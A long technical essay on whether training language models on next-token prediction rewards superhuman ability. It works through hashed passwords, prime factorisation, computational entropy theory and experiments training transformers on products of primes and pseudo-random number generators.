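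If the opponent also plays at random, the ideal player wins every round, while no feasible player can win more than about one in three. The trained program reaches that rate with no skill. Claim (a), that predicting a source can be harder than being that source, is true of this game, since the opponent only has to pick a move and encrypt it. Claim (d), that training will produce the abilities perfection would need, is false of it. The modest version of (c) is also true here, because being human isn't enough to win every round, which shows how little it implies about what a trained system can do.

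BabyBeluga, another commenter, thought Christiano was judging the essay by the wrong audience. Skilled engineers at Google had told BabyBeluga that even huge neural networks can't exceed human-level intelligence, because the internet is at that level, and they changed their minds when they heard the hash example. To answer the engineers, the example only has to show that the skill of a text's authors doesn't limit how much skill can be used in predicting it.

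### Made-up words and lottery numbers

Kulveit's argument from limited resources applies most directly to Yudkowsky's example of the invented word "mongo". He wrote that a mind that could give the word a 20% probability belonged among "weird and incomprehensible Gods". A merely very smart mind would devote little of its capacity to text introduced as a list of random words, especially if inferring how the person chose them took a lot of resources.

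Some invented figures show why. Raising the probability of "mongo" from one in 100,000 to 20% saves 14.3 bits each time the word appears. Suppose it appears once every billion tokens, and the same capacity could instead save a hundredth of a bit on an ordinary word that appears once every thousand. Using the capacity on the ordinary word would lower the average loss about 700 times as much. One commenter compared the choice to file compression, where a pattern recogniser has to be "worth its weight", but added that someone would need to study what language models actually do.

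Reducing loss is also different from doing what people find impressive. The commenter Ward A gave the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". Someone testing a model would check whether it names the right country next, but predicting "rainy" and "capital" counts just as much toward the loss. A bounded predictor may therefore become very good at things nobody thinks to test while remaining poor at the few that people care about.

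A predictor's limits also affect Yudkowsky's argument about human error. He compared a predictor to an actress who can play your mistakes without being prone to them. Kulveit divided mistakes roughly into systematic and random ones. Predicting random mistakes seemed to him a bit like predicting lottery numbers, but the simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to emulate the process that caused it. If a schoolboy always forgets to carry the one, you can predict his sums by forgetting it too. A bounded predictor might therefore be more like an imitator than the actress is, at least while predicting the boy's sums.

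Kulveit also used lotteries to answer the argument about time. Yudkowsky had written that GPT's loss function "would like" the model to be intelligent enough to predict a rap battle on the fly. Kulveit pointed out that people can improvise rap battles too, but his main objection was that we can learn very little about what a system will do from what its loss function "would like". Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers because success would pay so well. They can't do it, and we can't infer much about their minds from their trying.

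The lottery comparison combines two obstacles, missing information and infeasible computation. A predictor lacks the information to foresee a fair draw or tomorrow's news, whereas the factors of a large number are fixed by the number itself but take too much computation to find. It isn't clear which obstacle applies to "mongo". Connor Blake objected that text may carry too little information to reconstruct the thoughts behind it, just as a CT scan can reveal a tumour but not which gene mutated. If he is right about "mongo", an ideal predictor could not reach 20% either. Kulveit's conclusion holds for both obstacles, since a bounded system has nothing to learn in either case. It does not extend to cases such as the position of Mars, where a bounded system can lower its loss by reasoning better.

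In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one commenter defended Yudkowsky by pointing to the training procedure. A GPT faces problems no human could solve, and whenever it predicts badly, the procedure changes it into something that might do better, whereas nobody performs brain surgery on a person after a wrong prediction. Someone replied that brains also change after every wrong prediction, then offered a million dollars to anyone who could prove within five minutes that P ≠ NP, to suggest that a very hard task and a high reward wouldn't make a person much smarter. They added that the frightening thing is that human brains don't multiply in size every few months, not that the task is difficult.

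Yudkowsky's defender reported spending the five minutes in a quiet room and predicting the sensory input there rather well, and even better with closed eyes. This was only partly a joke. A brain in a quiet room has easy predictions to make, however hard perfect prediction would be, while a GPT in training has to predict difficult text whether it can or not. Developers can also change a network far more than experience changes a brain.

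### The slope of the loss

Next-token prediction often rewards slight progress, whereas the prize for proving P ≠ NP pays nothing until the proof is complete and so gives a learner no guidance. The best defence of the essay starts from this difference. It came in LessWrong's annual review of older posts, for which the essay became eligible at the end of 2024. Kulveit complained there that readers had let a famous author and a correct conclusion outweigh an invalid argument. A defender answered that Kulveit was looking at the minimum of the loss, the score of a perfect predictor, when the essay was about the slope of the loss at roughly human ability. If predicting somewhat better than a human still lowers the loss, training rewards that improvement, however far away the minimum is.

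Kulveit replied that he had never denied this. He objected to only one step, and said that the essay's sentences about a "harder" task naturally read as a mathematical comparison of two tasks. Another participant in the review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* saw nothing wrong with those sentences, arguing that predicting text is harder than predicting it as well as humans do, and that the same is true of playing chess or calculating the digits of pi. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant this.

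Both sides therefore accept claim (b), that the prediction task does not stop rewarding skill at the human level. But (c) then becomes an instance of something true of nearly every task that people do imperfectly. It still refutes the engineers who thought that human text limits a model to human-level skill, but it is no longer specific to GPTs.

The slope defence also changes which of Yudkowsky's examples matter. A hash gives a predictor no usable slope, because someone slightly better than today's cryptographers at attacking it would still have no practical chance of finding a 20-character random password, and would incur the same loss as everybody else. Products of primes provide a slope up to a point. On a list with products of every size, a model that learned to factor six-digit numbers would gain on those entries, and one that managed eight digits would gain on more, until the next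 digit took more computation than the network could perform. With Mars, any reduction in the position error helps. The hash pairs therefore make the best case for (a) but don't support the slope version of (b), which depends on the medical reports and scientific results for which nobody has a proof.

Even a favourable slope leaves (d) open. Gradient descent moves in small steps, and a better predictor can have a lower loss without any path of such steps leading to it. The defender used "gradient" in a weaker sense, to mean the reward that greater ability would bring.

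It also matters which ability training rewards. A commenter called titotal imagined an advanced GPT trained on every human chess game but no computer games. The model would learn to predict what Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, would do in a position. This would take a brilliant understanding of chess, but titotal expected Stockfish, a program built to win, to beat the model easily.

Tom Shlomi answered that texts often state an outcome before the events that led to it. If chess records named the winner before listing the moves, a good enough predictor might play superhuman chess when given a heading that said White had won. He added that texts listing the outputs of logic circuits before their inputs would train a good enough predictor to solve any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. He didn't expect a GPT to reach that level, but he attributed this to the architectures and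 training processes that the universe allows, not to the loss function. titotal accepted that a future GPT might beat the best human by matching patterns of winning play, but still thought this was an inefficient way to get good chess. In this example, training past human level rewards better prediction of humans, and whether that leads to better chess depends on how the text is arranged and how the model extrapolates.

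### Whether real architectures get far enough

One sceptical commenter saw no relevance in the essay. The commenter agreed that a perfect text predictor would have to be very smart in a very weird way, but saw no evidence that existing architectures could approach that, particularly at a realistic size and with a realistic amount of training data. So far, the commenter said, GPTs had produced plausible text with many mistakes that the human sources would never make.

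A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had not promised perfect predictors. Rebutting the imitation argument only requires that some superhuman skills might fit in a network's weights and be learnable in training. A system also would not need to reverse hashes to be dangerous. The commenter cited the continued growth of capabilities as developers built larger models as evidence that such skills might be learnable.

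The sceptic granted that GPTs had scaled better than almost anyone expected and might plausibly become dangerous, but asked why perfection mattered if the danger lay well short of it and might even come through plain imitation. The sceptic also argued that growth that looks exponential usually levels off, and that those who expected it to continue bore the burden of proof. The sceptic was more worried that developers don't have to rely on text prediction alone. When it brings diminishing returns, they can add something else and start a new period of growth. By the time of the review, another commenter called the question of a GPT trained only to predict human text "academic", since developers were also using human feedback and machine-written data.

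The sceptic's objection defeats the strong form of (d), in which training approaches perfection, but Yudkowsky had given that up with his remark about large primes. The answer about danger needs only (b) and a weaker form of (d), in which training yields some superhuman abilities. Neither side could establish by argument whether it does. We can't infer from the fact that growth usually levels off where it will do so, and past improvement with size is evidence about the sizes already built. We would need to know how far below the human score the loss of a network of a given size could fall, and how much of that distance training covers.

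### Predictors that copy human reasoning

The essay's title is a claim about what GPTs are, not only about the task they are trained on. A critical reviewer called this a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a safe one when challenged. The safe claim here is that developers train GPTs on a prediction task, and the bold one is that the resulting systems are predictors and not imitators. The reviewer thought the essay barely addressed the bold claim, and added that if Yudkowsky wanted to show that GPTs think differently from humans, the relevant point was that their task is different, not that it is harder.

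Christiano had made this testable. You can ask a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, or to predict a person thinking step by step about what will happen. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from having learned to copy useful steps of human reasoning, which work for the model for the same reasons they work for people. Christiano thought each method was better in some ways. A direct prediction can use tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack, while copying human steps seemed to him the most useful way to apply models to most economically valuable work.

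Kulveit likewise expected GPT-4 to contain both algorithms it had found itself because they helped with prediction and algorithms already implicit in human writing. The proportions matter for (b), because a method copied from human reasoning is no evidence that prediction has pushed a model beyond that reasoning. Christiano wrote that, in the limit, a model would be smart enough to have almost no use for the human steps. But he expected AI to transform the world well before then, so the balance between the two kinds of algorithm would remain an empirical question.

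## What the training loss rewards when the perfect answer is out of reach

When a source of text is simple enough, we can calculate exactly how much a bounded predictor gains from each ability. Suppose every page contains the hash of a password, followed by the password. Each password has eight characters drawn at random from 64 symbols, so it carries 8 × 6 = 48 bits. The hash comes from SHA-256, a widely used function, and is 64 characters long, or 256 bits.

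An ideal predictor has a total loss of 48 bits per page, because there are 2⁴⁸ equally likely pages. Nearly all of this loss falls on the first dozen characters of the hash, after which only one or two passwords fit. A predictor that can neither invert a hash nor check whether a password matches one loses 256 bits on the hash and 48 on the password, 304 in all. If the password comes first, any predictor that can compute SHA-256 loses 48 bits on the password and nothing on the hash.

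Computing hashes also helps a little when the hash comes first. Once seven of the password's eight characters are visible, a predictor can hash all 64 possible endings and see which one matches, which saves 6 bits. With 4,096 hash computations it can work out the last two characters, and each further character takes 64 times as much computation.

| Printed first | Hashes computed per token | Loss on hash (bits) | Loss on password (bits) | Total (bits) |
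|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | unlimited (ideal predictor) | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Hash | none | 256 | 48 | 304 |
| Hash | 64 | 256 | 42 | 298 |
| Hash | 4,096 | 256 | 36 | 292 |
| Password | none | 256 | 48 | 304 |
| Password | 1 | 0 | 48 | 48 |

The bounded optimum for these pages therefore depends heavily on the limit. There are about 280 trillion possible passwords, and a graphics card that computes ten billion hashes a second could hash them all in about eight hours. A predictor allowed that much computation before each token could match the ideal score. So could a predictor with a stored table of all the passwords, arranged by hash, but the table would take up about 1.7 petabytes, hundreds of times the size of a model with a trillion weights. SHA-256 takes 64 rounds of several operations each, one after another, so a language model with a hundred layers may not be able to compute even one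 hash in a single pass.

### Guessing the password

A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* described how a model could write perfect pairs of hashes and phrases with little computation. It could generate some phrases internally, compute their hashes, discard any phrase whose hash doesn't match the characters printed so far, and finally print the phrase that is left. The commenter argued that training would remove this strategy even if the model started with it.

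Suppose a predictor guesses one password, puts 1% of its probability on that password's hash, and spreads the other 99% evenly over all possible hashes. If the guess is wrong, the true hash gets 99% of the probability it would have had under an even spread, and the loss rises by log₂(1/0.99) = 0.0145 bits. If the guess is right, the loss is only 6.6 bits on the hash and almost nothing on the password, which saves about 297 bits. But a random guess is right on one page in 2⁴⁸, so the average saving is about 10⁻¹² bits, less than a ten-billionth of the loss that a wrong guess adds.

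The loss is lowest when each guess gets a probability equal to its chance of being right. Here that chance is so small that the best feasible prediction is equal probability for all 16 possible values of each hash character. Hashing passwords in advance helps only in proportion to how many are hashed. A predictor that does this for N passwords, and gives each matching password and hash their true joint probability of 2⁻⁴⁸, lowers the loss by 256 bits whenever the page contains one of those pairs. The average reduction is N/2⁴⁰ bits per page, or about a millionth of a bit for a million passwords.

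Another participant in the thread objected that raising the chance of a correct hash from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰ still has some benefit, and that a model might carry the strategy over from text that is easier to guess. The first commenter answered that giving each character its base rate, which they put at 1/64, beats any policy that succeeds so rarely. The benefit does exist, but it is less than a ten-millionth of a bit, and only for a predictor that gives the guess no more weight than its chance of being right justifies. The base rate is the wrong threshold, though. In the example above, a guess with a weight of 1% breaks even if it is right about once in 20,000 pages. The most popular passwords in leaked lists are far more common than that, so training rewards a model for knowing their hashes but offers no comparable reward for guessing random ones.

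A predictor that gives even odds gets a better training loss than a program that prints perfect pairs from a small set of passwords, because the program assigns zero probability to every other page.

To print a hash followed by its matching password, a program has to remember the password while it prints the hash. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) models a text generator as a series of small programs, one for each token. Each program can reread all the visible text, but private information, such as a random choice, reaches the next program only through a limited memory. The paper proves that a generator with k bits of private memory can be replaced by one that has no private memory but is roughly 2ᵏ times larger. For a 48-bit password, that factor is the number of passwords a brute-force search would have to try.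 Private memory would not improve the training loss, though, because the password in the model's memory would not be the one in the training text.

### Why training has no slope to follow

Even inverting every hash would barely lower a model's average loss. If one token in a million came from hashed passwords, and inverting the hashes saved 6 bits on each of those tokens, the average loss would fall by 0.000006 bits per token. If each step of gradient descent used four million tokens, about four would come from such passwords, or half of one password. On Kulveit's argument from limited resources, a network that could learn to invert hashes would still do better to use that capacity elsewhere.

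A small reward can guide training if partial success earns part of it, but partial success with a hash earns nothing. Cryptographers design hash functions so that changing one character of the input changes about half the bits of the output. If a predictor gets seven of the password's eight characters right and hashes its guess, the result matches the true hash in about four of 64 characters, as any random string would. A network that carried out 40 of the 64 rounds of SHA-256 correctly would do no better. Its predictions improve only once it can compute the whole function, and then only slightly. A network that could compute exactly one hash per token, and used it to test one possible ending, would reduce its loss on the password's last character by about 0.12 bits. The loss hardly changes while the network is developing this ability, so gradient descent has no signal to guide it there.

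On other hard questions, a partial method also lowers the loss. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, imagines a car passing with the licence plate 7614829 and a friend offering a bet that the number is composite. About 6% of numbers of this size are prime. This one is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which raises the estimated chance that it is prime to about 22%. (It is 271 × 28099.) Now suppose a text listed random numbers of this size, each followed by "prime" or "composite". A predictor that used only the 6% rate would have a loss of about 0.34 bits per answer. Testing for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 would reduce this to 0.21, and adding 7 would reduce it to 0.19. Testing every prime up to 2,760 would reduce it to zero. Each added test lowers the loss, so training could lead a network towards the full method one divisor at a time, as far as its size and depth allow.

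Most of Yudkowsky's examples allow some partial credit of this kind. A network that can't factor a product of two large primes can still learn that the last digit of each prime is 1, 3, 7 or 9, which lowers its loss on that digit by 1.3 bits compared with guessing among all ten digits. The loss rewards the network for learning everything that is easy to work out about the factors, but gives it no usable guidance towards the rest.

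### A floor for every set of predictors

The floor in these examples depends on which predictors we allow. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a general definition. Let V be the set of permitted predictors, for example all networks of a certain size. If the predictor sees x and has to predict y, the *V-entropy* is

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) over all f in V,

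where f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f gives to y after seeing x. (If no member of V attains the lowest value, the definition uses the value that they approach.) This is the bounded optimum, with V as the limit. If V contains every possible predictor, the V-entropy equals the ordinary entropy. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging V never raises it.

V-information is the amount by which seeing x lowers the V-entropy of y. In Shannon's theory, which ignores computational limits, the hash and the password each carry 48 bits of information about the other. If V contains only predictors that can compute a hash but can't invert one, seeing the password lowers their loss on the hash from 256 bits to zero. The password then carries 256 bits of usable information about the hash, while the hash carries almost none about the password.

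Computation can also create usable information, whereas in Shannon's theory it cannot add information. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA. The encrypted message determines the original, so decrypting it adds no Shannon information, but it gives anyone who wants to know what the message is about much more usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same idea to representations inside a learning system. A representation may contain plenty of Shannon information about a fact but encode it in such a convoluted form that a later stage can use little of it.

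Xu and colleagues also prove that V-information can be estimated from samples. If V is not too rich and no predictor in it gives extreme probabilities, the error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. But the estimate requires finding the predictor in V with the lowest loss on the sample. With neural networks, people use the predictor that gradient descent finds, and its loss may be higher. V-information is the difference between two minimum losses, so an estimate made this way can be too high or too low.

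Cryptographers had studied the case in which V contains all efficient programs. They call the floor *next-bit pseudoentropy*. They define it by replacing each bit of a text in turn with a more random bit, chosen so that no efficient test that sees the true bits before it can detect the change. The text has next-bit pseudoentropy of at least k if the entropies of some choice of replacement bits add up to k or more.

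On our pages, random characters can replace every character of the hash, because the password that would expose them has not appeared yet. The hash alone therefore contributes about 256 bits, although the real page has only 48 bits of entropy. (Strictly, the definition concerns what happens as texts grow longer, but the idea is the same.) A test that could see the whole page at once would detect any change to the hash by hashing the password. Vadhan and Zheng (2011) point out the same contrast in *Characterizing Pseudoentropy and Simplifying Pseudorandom Generator Constructions*, using a pseudorandom generator's output followed by its n-bit seed. If the output is m bits long, the text has at least m bits of next-bit pseudoentropy, but no more than n bits of pseudoentropy against tests that see the whole text.

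No efficient predictor can achieve a loss noticeably below this total because, as in the separation theorem, a clearly lower loss on the real bits would provide a test for distinguishing them from the replacements.

Vadhan and Zheng proved the harder converse, that some efficient predictor comes close to the floor. If a text doesn't have a certain amount of pseudoentropy, some efficient test can distinguish each sufficiently random replacement from the original. They combine these tests into one that works against every replacement, then build a predictor whose probability for each possible next bit grows exponentially with the combined test's score for that bit. The predictor's surplus over the entropy is as small as the theorem requires. *Unifying computational entropies via Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2019) expresses the result as a sum: for text divided into short blocks, the next-block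 pseudoentropy is the true entropy plus the surplus that no efficient program can avoid. Mazor and colleagues showed that this pseudoentropy is within two bits of the shortest average length that an efficient order-preserving compressor can achieve for the text.

Vadhan and Zheng prove a floor of at least n + log n bits for a text that consists of a one-way function's output followed by its random n-bit input. The true entropy is n bits, so the guaranteed surplus is only log n, compared with nearly n in the separation theorem of Mazor and colleagues, which uses a pseudorandom generator. The surplus is smaller because the definition of a one-way function requires only that efficient programs almost never recover the whole input. A program might still recover most of it. Even with the strongest function, an efficient program can find the last few bits by trying the possibilities, as with the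 final character of the password.

Arnon and colleagues stress that the limit holds even if a developer chooses the next-token programs with full knowledge of the source, so no training method can get below these floors.

### Probabilities for questions that are already settled

The number on a licence plate is enough, in principle, to determine whether it is prime, but ordinary probability theory doesn't explain what probability a predictor should assign to each answer if it can't work out which is correct. Two mathematical theories from 2016 are attempts to explain this.

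Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed one of them in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a reasoner who sets the prices in a market for mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays a dollar if somebody proves it, and its price is the probability the reasoner gives the statement. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible profits grow without limit. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader can exploit the market. The main theorem is that such a reasoner exists and a computer can run it.

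The market might sell shares that each pay a dollar if a particular digit of π is 7, where the digit is so far along that nobody can compute it in time. If the price stayed at 5 cents, a trader could buy one share each day and collect a dollar about one time in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents. If the price stayed at 15 cents, the trader could sell instead. At 10 cents neither method works. A trader could still profit by predicting which digits were 7s, but not if the digits look random to every reasoner with the inductor's running time. *Logical Induction* shows that under this condition the inductor's probabilities settle at 10%. It also shows that an inductor learns patterns before it can prove them. If an efficient program lists only provable statements, the inductor comes to give each new one a probability near 1 by the day it appears, however long the proof would take to find.

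This gives a bounded predictor a principled reason to use even odds on a question whose answer is already fixed. But the theorem places no limit on how long the probabilities take to settle, so we can't use it to predict what a network will have learned after a few trillion tokens.

Kosoy's theory, the other of the two, comes closer to measuring a predictor's score. For a family of yes-or-no questions, an optimal polynomial-time estimator is an efficient program P such that, for every efficient program Q,

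average squared error of P ≤ average squared error of Q + a negligible amount.

The error is the difference between the program's probability and the true answer, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. In one example, the question concerns a *hard-core* bit of a one-way function. This bit is easy to compute from the function's input, but no efficient program can guess it from the output noticeably better than a coin toss. Kosoy proves that always answering 1/2 is then optimal. This takes no skill, although a predictor with unlimited computation would get every answer right.

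Kosoy also proves that optimal estimators are calibrated, under some conditions. For instance, among questions to which such an estimator gives a 20% to 30% probability of yes, the share whose answer is yes approaches that range as the problems grow. The probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up correctly, and a version of conditional probability also works, so the best bounded answers behave much like ordinary probabilities. The theory uses squared error and language models use the logarithmic penalty, but both are lowest on average when a predictor gives the true probability. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) describes work that extends Vadhan and Zheng's approach to a wide family of entropy measures, each with its own way of measuring error.

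### What a minimal loss guarantees

Cao and Vempala's main theorem partly answers the question of what a predictor near the floor can do. It applies to recurrent neural networks, which read a text token by token and carry a set of internal values forward. The theorem uses tests to compare a model's continuations with real ones. Each test takes the text so far and the next k tokens, then outputs yes or no. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs yes for the model's text and for real text, averaged over all positions.

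Cao and Vempala prove that if a model has the lowest next-token loss among networks of a suitable size, no test that a recurrent network of size ℓ or less can carry out within a given running time has an advantage above a chosen tolerance ε. The required size grows at most in proportion to k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, however long the documents are.

The proof shows how a loss computed one token at a time can reward getting longer passages right. Suppose some test has an advantage of α. Then a slightly larger network could run through every possible continuation of k tokens, apply the test to each, and lower the probability of those the test picks out as typical of the model. Cao and Vempala calculate that this would reduce the loss by at least α²/4k nats per token. With a window of ten tokens and an advantage of 0.1, the reduction would be 0.00025 nats. So if the next size up can't reduce the loss by that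 much, no such test exists. The loss starts at a finite value and can't go below zero, so improvements this large can happen at only a limited number of sizes. A developer who picks a starting size at random from a long enough range therefore has at least a 90% chance of picking one where no such test exists, and doesn't need to know what the tests are.

Cao and Vempala illustrate this with texts of multi-step arithmetic or logic. If a small network can check whether a derivation is correct, then a large enough model with minimal loss will produce derivations that are nearly always correct, as long as they fit in the window. The theorem limits the model's size, but allows it a running time between tokens that can grow exponentially with k, long enough to try all the continuations. This is why the result doesn't contradict their own example of the prime factors, even though a small network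 can also check a factorisation by multiplying. Cao and Vempala write that such a long running time appears unavoidable for texts such as factorisations. A real language model doesn't have that much time, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it as it stands.

A model can also pass the tests while failing on rare tokens, because a test's advantage is averaged over all positions. If a model were perfect except on hashed passwords, at one token in a million, no test would have an advantage above one in a million, and the model would pass at any tolerance a developer is likely to choose. To rule out that failure, we would need a tolerance ε below 10⁻⁶, and the bound on running time has 1/ε² in its exponent.

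### Whether there is one optimum, and whether training reaches it

If we fix a network's architecture and store each weight in 16 bits, there are only finitely many possible networks, so at least one has the lowest loss on a given source. That loss is the bounded optimum. Usually many networks reach it, because swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, leaves every prediction unchanged.

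With a looser limit such as "all efficient programs", there may be no best predictor. One example is again a one-way function's output followed by its n-bit input. A program that makes n² trials can find the last 2 log₂ n bits of the input, one that makes n³ trials can find the last 3 log₂ n, and both count as efficient. If the function is strong, every efficient predictor is therefore less accurate than a slower one that is still efficient. Kosoy handles this by treating any improvement achievable with a polynomial increase in resources as negligible. If estimators also get a short string of built-in hints for each problem size, an optimal estimator exists for every yes-or-no problem, and any two optimal estimators give nearly the same answers.

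The bounded optimum also changes with the order in which a model writes. Arnon and colleagues study models that can insert a token anywhere in the text so far. Such a model could write the password first and then insert the hash in front of it. They prove that insertion models can easily generate these pairs for every one-way function, although no efficient model can generate them from left to right without private memory. They also construct a pseudorandom generator whose output an insertion model can produce without private memory, but no efficient model restricted to a fixed order can, whichever order it uses.

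A limit on size also means that the network that is best on average need not be best on any particular kind of page. A network trained only on chess records would predict them better than an equally large network trained on the whole internet. So even if we knew the lowest loss a billion-weight network could reach on hashed passwords or medical reports, we couldn't assume that the best billion-weight network for the whole internet would reach it.

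None of the theorems shows that gradient descent finds the optimum. Kosoy gives a method that finds an optimal estimator for problems whose examples are easy to generate along with their answers. It runs every program up to a certain length on a large sample and keeps the one with the smallest error. This is feasible only for very short programs. Each extra bit doubles the number of programs to run, so the method can't search for a language model, whose weights take up billions of bits. Cao and Vempala assume that the developer has found the network with the lowest loss. They acknowledge that a good network might exist but be intractable to find, and they leave open how much text the search would need.

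For some sources, such as the one from Kearns and colleagues whose last bit depends on secret positions, we have good reason to think that training must fall short of the bounded optimum. If we included training time in the limit and counted only predictors that a training run can find, the trained model would be at the optimum almost by definition. We could then no longer use the concept to separate what a network can't represent from what training didn't find.

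Nobody knows the bounded optimum of any large network on natural text. A trained model's loss gives only an upper limit on it. If developers train a network of the same size on more text and it gets a lower loss on new text, the earlier model had not reached the optimum. If the loss levels off, the curve alone doesn't show whether the network has reached the limit of its size or gradient descent has failed to find better weights.

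## Experiments on text that contains a hard computation

Nobody knows the entropy of natural text, so nobody can say how far a trained model's loss is above it. An experimenter who designs the source of the text can calculate the ideal loss exactly, train a network on that text and measure how far the network's loss is above the ideal. Researchers have done this with products of primes, an example from Yudkowsky's list, and with random-number generators.

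### Primes and their products

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, trained some networks on natural text and others on strings that contain a prime p, a larger prime q, and their product with its digits reversed, in that order. With four-digit numbers, 19 times 23 would appear as 0019 × 0023 ↔ 73400000. Reversing the product puts the units digit first, which is where long multiplication starts. The actual strings used primes below 100,000, written with five digits each. The symbols × and ↔ together took up ten tokens, which gave the network extra passes to compute the product.

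Papadopoulos and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-2 Medium, which has about 405 million weights, on 100 million random pairs. The forward model read each string as printed. The backward model read it in reverse, so it had to predict q and p after seeing their product, much as a reader of Yudkowsky's list would. There are about 46 million possible pairs, all equally likely, so the entropy is ln(46 million) = 17.64 nats in either direction.

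| Part of the string | Forward, ideal | Forward, reached | Backward, ideal | Backward, reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller prime p | 8.98 | 8.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Larger prime q | 8.67 | 8.67 | 0 | 8.41 |
| Product | 0 | 4.55 | 17.64 | 21.56 |
| Total (nats) | 17.64 | 22.20 | 17.64 | 29.99 |

(The paper's text gives the backward total as 30.2 nats, but the parts add up to 29.99.)

The forward model matched the ideal on both primes. On the product, its loss was 4.55 nats, about the same as if it had guessed two of the ten digits at random. Computers multiply five-digit numbers instantly, so this loss reflects what the network had learned. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect bigger networks and longer training to remove it.

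The backward model learned to divide, predicting p almost perfectly once it had seen the product and q. But it could hardly factor at all. Its loss on q was only 0.57 nats (less than one bit) below 8.98 nats, the best possible loss without seeing the product.

Even that small saving probably involved no factoring, because the size of the product alone narrows down its factors. A product close to ten billion must have two factors close to 100,000, whereas a product of one billion allows q to be anything from about 32,000 to 100,000. An estimate based on how densely primes occur suggests that this information saves about 0.58 nats. By a similar estimate, a predictor that used only the typical size of such products and the fact that nearly all of them end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 would have a loss of about 21.6 nats on the product, and the model's loss was 21.56. Products of primes larger than 3 are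 never divisible by 3, and using that fact would have saved another 0.4 nats, so the model doesn't seem to have learned it.

Partial progress toward learning to factor would lower the loss on these strings only slightly. A model that tested the product for divisibility by all 25 primes below 100 would find a factor in only about one string in 190, and would lower its loss by less than 0.05 nats on average.

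Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that language models of reasonable size probably can't represent a solution to the backward task, because such a solution would be an efficient factoring algorithm. That argument applies to large primes, but not to the numbers they used. Trying every prime below 100,000 takes at most 9,592 divisions, which take a laptop well under a millisecond. A table of all 46 million products and their larger factors would take up about 300 megabytes, less than the network's weights. The training data contained each pair about twice on average. An efficient program can therefore reach the ideal loss in both directions. The surplus of 12.35 nats measures how far this network fell short after this training, and doesn't show a limit on efficient predictors. We also don't know how much the surplus would have shrunk with longer training, since the paper gives neither the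 length of the training nor results from repeat runs for this experiment.

Earlier attempts to factor numbers with neural networks had similar results. According to *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees* (2025), Jansen and Nakayama concluded in 2005 that the digits of a number behave like noise apart from superficial correlations, and Nene and Uludag found in 2022 that modern networks did worse as the numbers grew longer.

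### Simple random-number generators

No one knows an easy way to factor large numbers. For the simplest random-number generators an easy method of prediction does exist, so they can test whether training finds it. A linear congruential generator produces each number from the one before, using a multiplier a, an increment c and a modulus m:

next number = remainder of (a × current number + c) after division by m.

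With m = 16, a = 5, c = 3 and a starting value of 1, the generator prints 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6 and then repeats. Odd and even numbers alternate, and the remainders after division by 4 repeat in the pattern 1, 0, 3, 2, even though the sequence looks irregular. In general, if m is a power of two and the generator visits every number below m, the lowest binary digit repeats every 2 steps, the next every 4, the next every 8, and so on.

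Anyone who knows m can work out the rest from three numbers. In the example, the first two differences are 7 and 3, and 5 is the only multiplier below 16 that turns 7 into 3 (5 × 7 = 35, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 16). An ideal predictor therefore makes no mistakes from the fourth number on, and matching it takes very little computation.

In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind GPT, to predict the next number in such sequences. They tested each network on multipliers and increments absent from its training data, so it had to infer the rule from the numbers it was given. For m = 2,048, a network with one layer and a single attention head (a component that looks up earlier tokens) could do this, but it needed far more than three numbers. Its accuracy jumped each time the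 count of visible numbers reached a power of two.

The steps reflect the method the network had learned. To predict the next number, it looked back by the largest power of two that the visible sequence allowed. If that was 64 places, the number there had to have the same lowest six binary digits as the next number, so the network copied them. It worked out the higher digits from several other positions, which it attended to less strongly. When Tao and colleagues blocked all but the most strongly attended position, the network could still copy the low digits but could no longer predict the high ones. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication of its size or digits, yet its internal codes grouped the numbers by whether they were odd or even and by their remainder after division by 4.

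Networks needed at least three layers to predict sequences whose modulus was also new. In a four-layer network, one attention head picked out the largest numbers so far. Every number in a sequence is below the modulus, so the largest ones give a rough estimate of it. Other heads grouped numbers by their remainders after division by small primes. To test the role of the head that picked out the largest numbers, Tao and colleagues gave the network a sequence with modulus 2,048 but replaced that head's output with its output from a sequence with modulus 1,024. The network then often predicted numbers below 1,024.

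Tao and colleagues also tried a larger known modulus, 2³² (about 4.3 billion). A two-layer network trained on about a million sequences could still reach 100% accuracy on new multipliers and increments. The count of numbers it needed to see grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus, so a modulus 65,536 times as large required about 16 times as many. Training was unreliable at this size. Only one of five runs reached 100% and stayed there, whereas every run shown for a modulus of 2²⁰ did. Tao and colleagues tested unfamiliar moduli only up to about 2¹⁶.

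### Generators that scramble their output

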